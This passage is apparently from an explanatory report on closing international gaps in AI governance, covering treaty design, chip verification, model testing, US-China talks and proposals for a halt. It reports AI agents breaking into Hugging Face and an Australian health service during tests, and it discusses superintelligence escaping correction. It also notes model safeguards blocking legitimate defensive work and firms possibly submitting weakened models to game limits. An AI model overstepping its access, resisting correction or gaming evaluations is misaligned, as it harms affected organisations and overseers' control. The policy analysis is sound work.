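Staying out of the treaty became more expensive as more countries joined. Suppose that staying out saves a country 10 units a year but costs it 0.2 units of trade for each member. With 20 members, it loses 4 units and is better off outside, but with 60 members, it loses 12 and is better off joining. The tipping point is 50 members. The negotiators made a tipping point easier to reach by agreeing that the treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries, representing two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified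 it.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures turned a free-riding problem into a coordination problem. In the terms of the two-country games, they changed the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where each country wants to join if enough others do.

The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay for the change. China and India, which had held out for financial help, joined within the next two years. The effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the trade measures, and the two probably worked best together.

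Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally targeted. UN-backed scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

Some producers still cheated. Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of one banned gas had risen by about 25% since 2012. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Illegal production couldn't stay secret for long because the gas ended up in the air, where other countries could measure it without permission.

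The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that an agreement on AI would lack. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs that did the same jobs at a reasonable cost. No country expected CFCs to help it win a war or gain a lasting economic lead. The US government calculated that the treaty would be worth far more to Americans than it cost them, mostly by preventing skin cancers, so the world's largest economy had a reason to act even if other countries hesitated.

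### What separates success from failure

Four differences explain much of the record:

| Control | What people had to move | Other suppliers | Detecting evasion | Penalty for staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Copyable software | Companies in at least 35 countries | Very hard | None |
| Spyware | Copyable software, with support from the vendor | Vendors in several countries | Hard, because of hidden ownership | Little |
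| ChatGPT in Italy | Nothing, only a connection | OpenAI's own service abroad | Hard for individual users | None |
| AI chips | Physical goods | A few countries for the best chips and machines | Possible but often slow | Loss of some American technology |
| CFCs | Physical goods | A limited number of chemical producers | Easier, through air samples | Loss of trade with members |

Copyability matters most because it determines how much harm one failure does. Suppose inspectors stop 90% of attempts to get past a control, and smugglers make ten attempts. If each attempt carries the same number of chips, 10% of the chips get through on average. If each carries a copy of the same model, the smugglers need only one to get through, because they can copy it, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

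Physical goods can still be hard to control. Chips are small and valuable, so smuggling them is profitable. Controls on the machines that make chips have worked better. A lithography machine is as big as a bus, and only a few companies make one. It also needs regular service from its manufacturer, so a government can cut off support even after a sale.

The number of suppliers matters because any supplier outside the agreement can provide what the others withhold. The chip controls needed only a few governments to cooperate, whereas encryption rules would have needed dozens. Frontier AI is closer to chips, since only a few companies can build the best models. But those companies are in two rival countries, while the key suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment are mostly in the United States or places friendly to it.

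Penalizing countries for staying outside an agreement works only if members can detect who is breaking the rules and have something the outsiders want. The United States could press Dutch and Japanese companies because they rely on American technology and customers. China has responded to the chip controls by trying to rely less on American technology. The Montreal Protocol avoided that reaction because any country could escape the penalty by joining, whereas China could not escape the chip controls by making promises about how it will use AI.

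Five cases are too few to show exactly how much each difference matters, but they do suggest which parts of AI are easiest to control. Chips and the machines that make them are the easiest, because they are physical and come from few suppliers. Hosted models are harder, because customers can hide behind subsidiaries, resellers and VPNs, but the host can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the model is as hard to control as encryption software was.

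## How could the gaps between countries be closed?

The Montreal Protocol worked partly because countries that stayed outside it lost trade. Some proposals for AI copy that idea, while others rely on agreement between Washington and Beijing or among the companies. Every proposal needs a way to notice cheating and a reason for outsiders to join:

| Proposal | How members would notice cheating | Why an outsider would join | Where it could break |
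|---|---|---|---|
| Certify countries and limit trade with the rest | Audits of national regulators | Access to markets and chips | Free downloads cross borders without any trade |
| Test every model before American sites host it | Hosts check for a certificate | Access to American customers | Copies on foreign sites |
| US-China limits on large training runs | Chip counts, inspections, whistleblowers | Fear of what the other is building | Hidden chips and distrust |
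| A capability limit agreed by companies | Outside measurement of every model, even unreleased ones | Little cost to a company below the limit | A poor yardstick |
| A global halt | Chip counts and limits on research | Belief that the danger threatens everyone | Lack of political will |

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license and inspect the developers in their own countries. The organisation would check that each country had written the international standards into law and could enforce them.

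Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines. If a country falls short of the agency's standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can stop its airlines from operating in the United States.

In one version of the AI scheme, a certified country would require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers. The training threshold is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in California's law and in China's draft export controls, but Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it over time.

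Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The organisation could make these trade rules a condition of certification. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, so each government is tempted to leave it to the others. The penalty would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to get the international rules changed.

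Joining the organisation would be cheap for poorer countries, because it could monitor their companies for them. Countries with leading developers worry that foreign inspectors will steal secrets. Auditing regulators instead of laboratories reduces that risk.

The import rule would be hard to apply, since a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a car. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that banning such goods was not feasible. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key market left, others might follow until the stricter version of the scheme collapsed.

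Published weights are a bigger problem, because losing export markets would hurt a developer that sells its model but wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a free one. The scheme would therefore have to include China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. A bloc without China could still deny chips to outsiders, but the United States already does that.

Many countries might see such a bloc as a way to keep them behind. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If that organisation wrote its own standards, countries could choose whichever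 certificate was more convenient.

### Tests before hosting

One country could start a narrower scheme alone. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model, American or foreign, against these standards. Cloud companies and download sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could host a foreign open-weight model only if it had passed.

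Just Security makes a similar case and adds that testing would continue after release, so regulators could withdraw a certificate if a later test found a flaw. It lists several candidates to run the tests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an industry body supervised by the government, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would instead have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors.

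Chinese developers would have a reason to take part, because American companies are valuable customers. The Chinese government could hardly object on principle, since it already screens models before companies offer them to the public. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed that outsiders can test a Chinese model without much help from its developer.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, would presumably have failed under the rule. American sites would then have had to remove its file, but sites in other countries could still have offered it.

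The rule would do more to stop people from running the model than from downloading it. Most people don't own enough AI chips to run a model that large, so they rent chips. If American cloud companies refused to run a failed model, an attacker would have to rent abroad, buy hardware or settle for a weaker model. That would slow some criminals but probably few governments.

The hardest part of designing the test is deciding whether to count safeguards. If auditors leave them on, an open-weight model could pass even though its users can remove them. If auditors switch them off for every model, most frontier models might fail. The sensible rule is to test each model in the form an attacker can get, with safeguards for hosted models and without them for open weights. This would treat American and Chinese developers alike, but it would effectively ban open release above some level of ability.

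Özcan and colleagues accept that consequence. They want developers to release weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They point out that licence terms are a weak substitute, because Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

### The case for banning Chinese models

Some American officials would rather restrict Chinese models than test them. Just Security reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, these officials suggested an emergency order against commercial dealings with Chinese models, a ban on government use, and warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. They also considered applying export controls to American companies' imports.

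A ban has some advantages over a test. It needs no agreed standard and no cooperation from the Chinese government, and it would deprive Chinese developers of American customers. If those developers built their models by copying American ones, as officials allege, a ban would also make copying less profitable. It would also cover dangers that a hacking test might miss, such as a hidden weakness that someone had deliberately trained into a model.

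The evidence that Moonshot copied Fable 5 is weak. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that any effect on Kimi K3 was unlikely because Fable 5 came out only five weeks before it and was offline for about half of that time. Just Security argues that a company with a real complaint should take it to the US International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the US market.

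A ban would also be expensive for American companies. According to MacCarthy, Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the search company Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor also use Chinese models. An open letter from 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later signed it. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models, and it supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

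A ban on Chinese models would protect against misuse less well than a test. Criminals would ignore both, but a ban would also take safe models away from honest users, and it would do nothing about a dangerous open-weight model from an American or French developer. A narrow ban on Chinese models in military systems and power grid controls is easier to justify, because a hidden weakness there could do great damage and the government can check what operators install. The Defense Department already has such a rule for its own systems.

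Bans also invite retaliation. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing fears of American surveillance. He doubts that Washington could persuade other countries to join a boycott after it showed in June that it could switch off American models overnight.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry still calls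 the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel between the United States and China would not limit any model or require inspections, and each country would benefit if the other quickly warned it about an AI agent that had escaped or attacked something. Such a warning could also stop a government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence.

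In mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

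The channel also depends on companies noticing their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their 2026 testing incidents only days or weeks afterwards, and a government can't warn another until it has been told. A channel between two countries also wouldn't help a third. For example, in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise.

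Before the next US–China summit, in Shenzhen on 18–19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Afterwards, Bessent announced a different result, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*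 (2026)). Checking compliance would also be very difficult, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks but no specific safety mechanism. At the same summit, Trump spoke against global regulation that could stifle AI. The November round therefore produced a principle for military AI but no public commitment on releasing civilian models, where most of the gaps between countries lie.

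Both governments are still competing despite the dialogue. The United States tightened its chip controls the week of the summit, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

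Still, the incident channel could be a useful start. Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build a global alert system and ways to verify each other's promises. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which need the least trust.

### Checking promises through chips

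A limit on training would need much stronger verification. Most verification plans start with chips, which use a lot of electricity and are easier to track than software.

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. To track their location, Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of owners in which every AI chip has a unique identity. Inspectors could also check a chip's rough location by having a trusted server send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within four milliseconds, the message and reply can each have travelled at most 600 kilometres, so the chip could be in Singapore but not in Shenzhen.

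To find out what chips are doing, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that they occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to see whether the record and the snapshots matched. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a cheater used 1% of its declared chips for a secret run, a random check of 300 chips would catch at least one of them with a probability of

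1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This works only for declared chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, 10,000 hidden H100s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would need 29 days. By Epoch AI's central estimate, a tenth of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could complete the run in about six weeks if it were all in one place. So a US-China agreement would have to begin with a credible count of the chips that both countries already have, including some that neither government has tracked.

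Hiding a large data centre would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. Satellite images can reveal one, but they give only a rough idea of its capacity, as with Huawei's Horinger site. They also can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about combining methods. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If each of three independent layers had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have an 88% chance. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these devices.

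Countries would also have to trust the monitoring technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features and "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Beijing is unlikely to accept monitoring built into chips by an American company. Devices that Chinese and American engineers design and inspect together might be more acceptable, but they would take longer to build.

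Verification is more promising for large training runs than for misuse. It could show that nobody has secretly trained a much larger model, but it couldn't detect someone running a published model on a few dozen chips.

### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

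As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model might give it one in eight and have a perplexity of 8.

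The measure is attractive because it gives one number for any language model, takes little computing power to calculate, and tends to improve steadily as developers use more data and computing power. Predicting a difficult text well also requires some understanding of its subject.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He warned that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

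That last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and use all its computing power to train skills like hacking. The limit would then hold back the model's general knowledge while its more dangerous abilities kept growing.

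Companies could also dispute the perplexity score, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total loss (the sum of −ln pᵢ) of 500. The model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, while the one that divides it into 200 has a perplexity of e²·⁵, or about 12.2. Testers could fix this by calculating the loss per character instead. It is harder to stop a company from submitting a deliberately weakened model.

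A better measure would combine perplexity with secret tests of dangerous abilities and the total computing used, including for reinforcement learning. This would be harder to game than a single measure. Testers would also need access to unreleased models, or a company could keep its public models below the limit while exceeding it in its own research.

A company some months behind loses nothing by promising to respect a limit it hasn't reached. That makes it easy for Moonshot to join, but its signature would be only weak evidence that it will stop when it reaches the limit. Meanwhile the leaders would have to wait while the others caught up. They might accept that if they trusted the others to stop at the same point, but that trust would again require verification.

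### Common tests and incident reports

Rivals may find it easier to share safety processes than to accept limits. A country that adopts a good test for biological risk learns something useful about its own models even if no other country uses the test. But a limit may leave a country worse off if others ignore it. Altman has called for fast, shared reports of incidents, and he would benefit from them even if OpenAI's competitors kept racing.

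Some of the groundwork already exists. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together. The Chinese developer Z.AI helped write a risk framework that covers when to release open weights. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms and draw on the same few international documents.

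The same study found that the countries differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model together with a numerical threshold. Two countries could therefore both promise to test "advanced" models and still disagree about whether a particular model needs testing. To adopt a common test, they would need to agree on which models must take it.

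Sharing tests is risky because a detailed test for biological weapons shows which steps are hardest for an attacker, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Countries could instead share methods and results while each keeps its own questions secret. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly expects US-China cooperation to start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

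Common safeguard standards would also have to allow legitimate defensive work. When Hugging Face tried to use closed American models against the agents that had broken into its systems, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Standards should also measure how often safeguards block people with a legitimate reason, because judging safeguards only by how much they block would make this problem worse.

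Shared processes alone could close much of the gap between countries for hosted models. Once testers in one country find a jailbreak, developers everywhere could check for it and repair it. Shared processes aren't enough for open weights, because nobody can repair the copies people have downloaded. A shared test helps there only if a developer that gets a bad result decides not to publish the weights.

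Even so, a common test could help a lot if it changed that decision. In the earlier example, the chance that all five developers held back dangerous weights for a year was 59%. If a shared test raised each developer's chance of holding back from 90% to 98%, the chance for all five would be about 90%. Some developers may publish dangerous weights because they haven't looked closely, and they might wait if a test revealed the danger. A test wouldn't stop a developer that knows the risk and publishes anyway, so countries also need at least a shared ban on releasing the weights of models that fail the test.

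### The argument for a binding halt

Some researchers think that all of these measures are too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever country or company built it. They call for an international ban on developing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

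1. Developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand them well enough to control what they end up wanting.
2. A system much more capable than people could defeat any attempt to correct it, so developers couldn't learn from the first serious failure.
3. One such system anywhere would be enough, so restraint by most developers doesn't help.
4. Only a halt that covers every country can therefore prevent the disaster.

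If the first two steps are right, the rest follows fairly easily, and improving safety processes won't solve the problem because it depends on surviving failures. The third step is a pure case of the weakest-link problem. A limit that rises when companies show "adequate" safeguards would also be dangerous, because companies would always be under pressure to call their safeguards adequate.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a halt might work. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. People could keep using existing models that were safe. At the training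 speed used above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is why smaller groups could go unmonitored.

A halt is in one way easier to check than a rising limit, because inspectors would only have to establish whether anyone had carried out a large training run, not whether a model was safe. But a fixed cap on computing gets weaker as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Policing what scientists think about and write on whiteboards would be far more intrusive and much less reliable than counting chips, which is already hard.

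Countries that refused to join would be an even harder problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that members might have to destroy a rogue data centre. Making that threat against a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends mostly on the first two steps of the argument. Someone who thinks loss of control is almost certain should accept nearly any workable halt, while someone who puts the chance at 1% and expects developers to get useful warnings from weaker systems first would find tests and staged limits more sensible. Current models have given such warnings, including the 2026 testing incidents, and developers have repaired some of the faults. This is some evidence for gradual improvement, but Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that none of those models was capable enough to resist the repair.

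Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. Amodei is willing to support a verifiable global freeze, and Altman and Brockman have made a statement about surrendering control, which suggests that companies are more open to the idea than before. But Trump has so far rejected much weaker global rules. A successful halt wouldn't withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other published model, but it would stop attackers from getting much better ones and give defenders more than a few months to fix the weaknesses that existing models can exploit.
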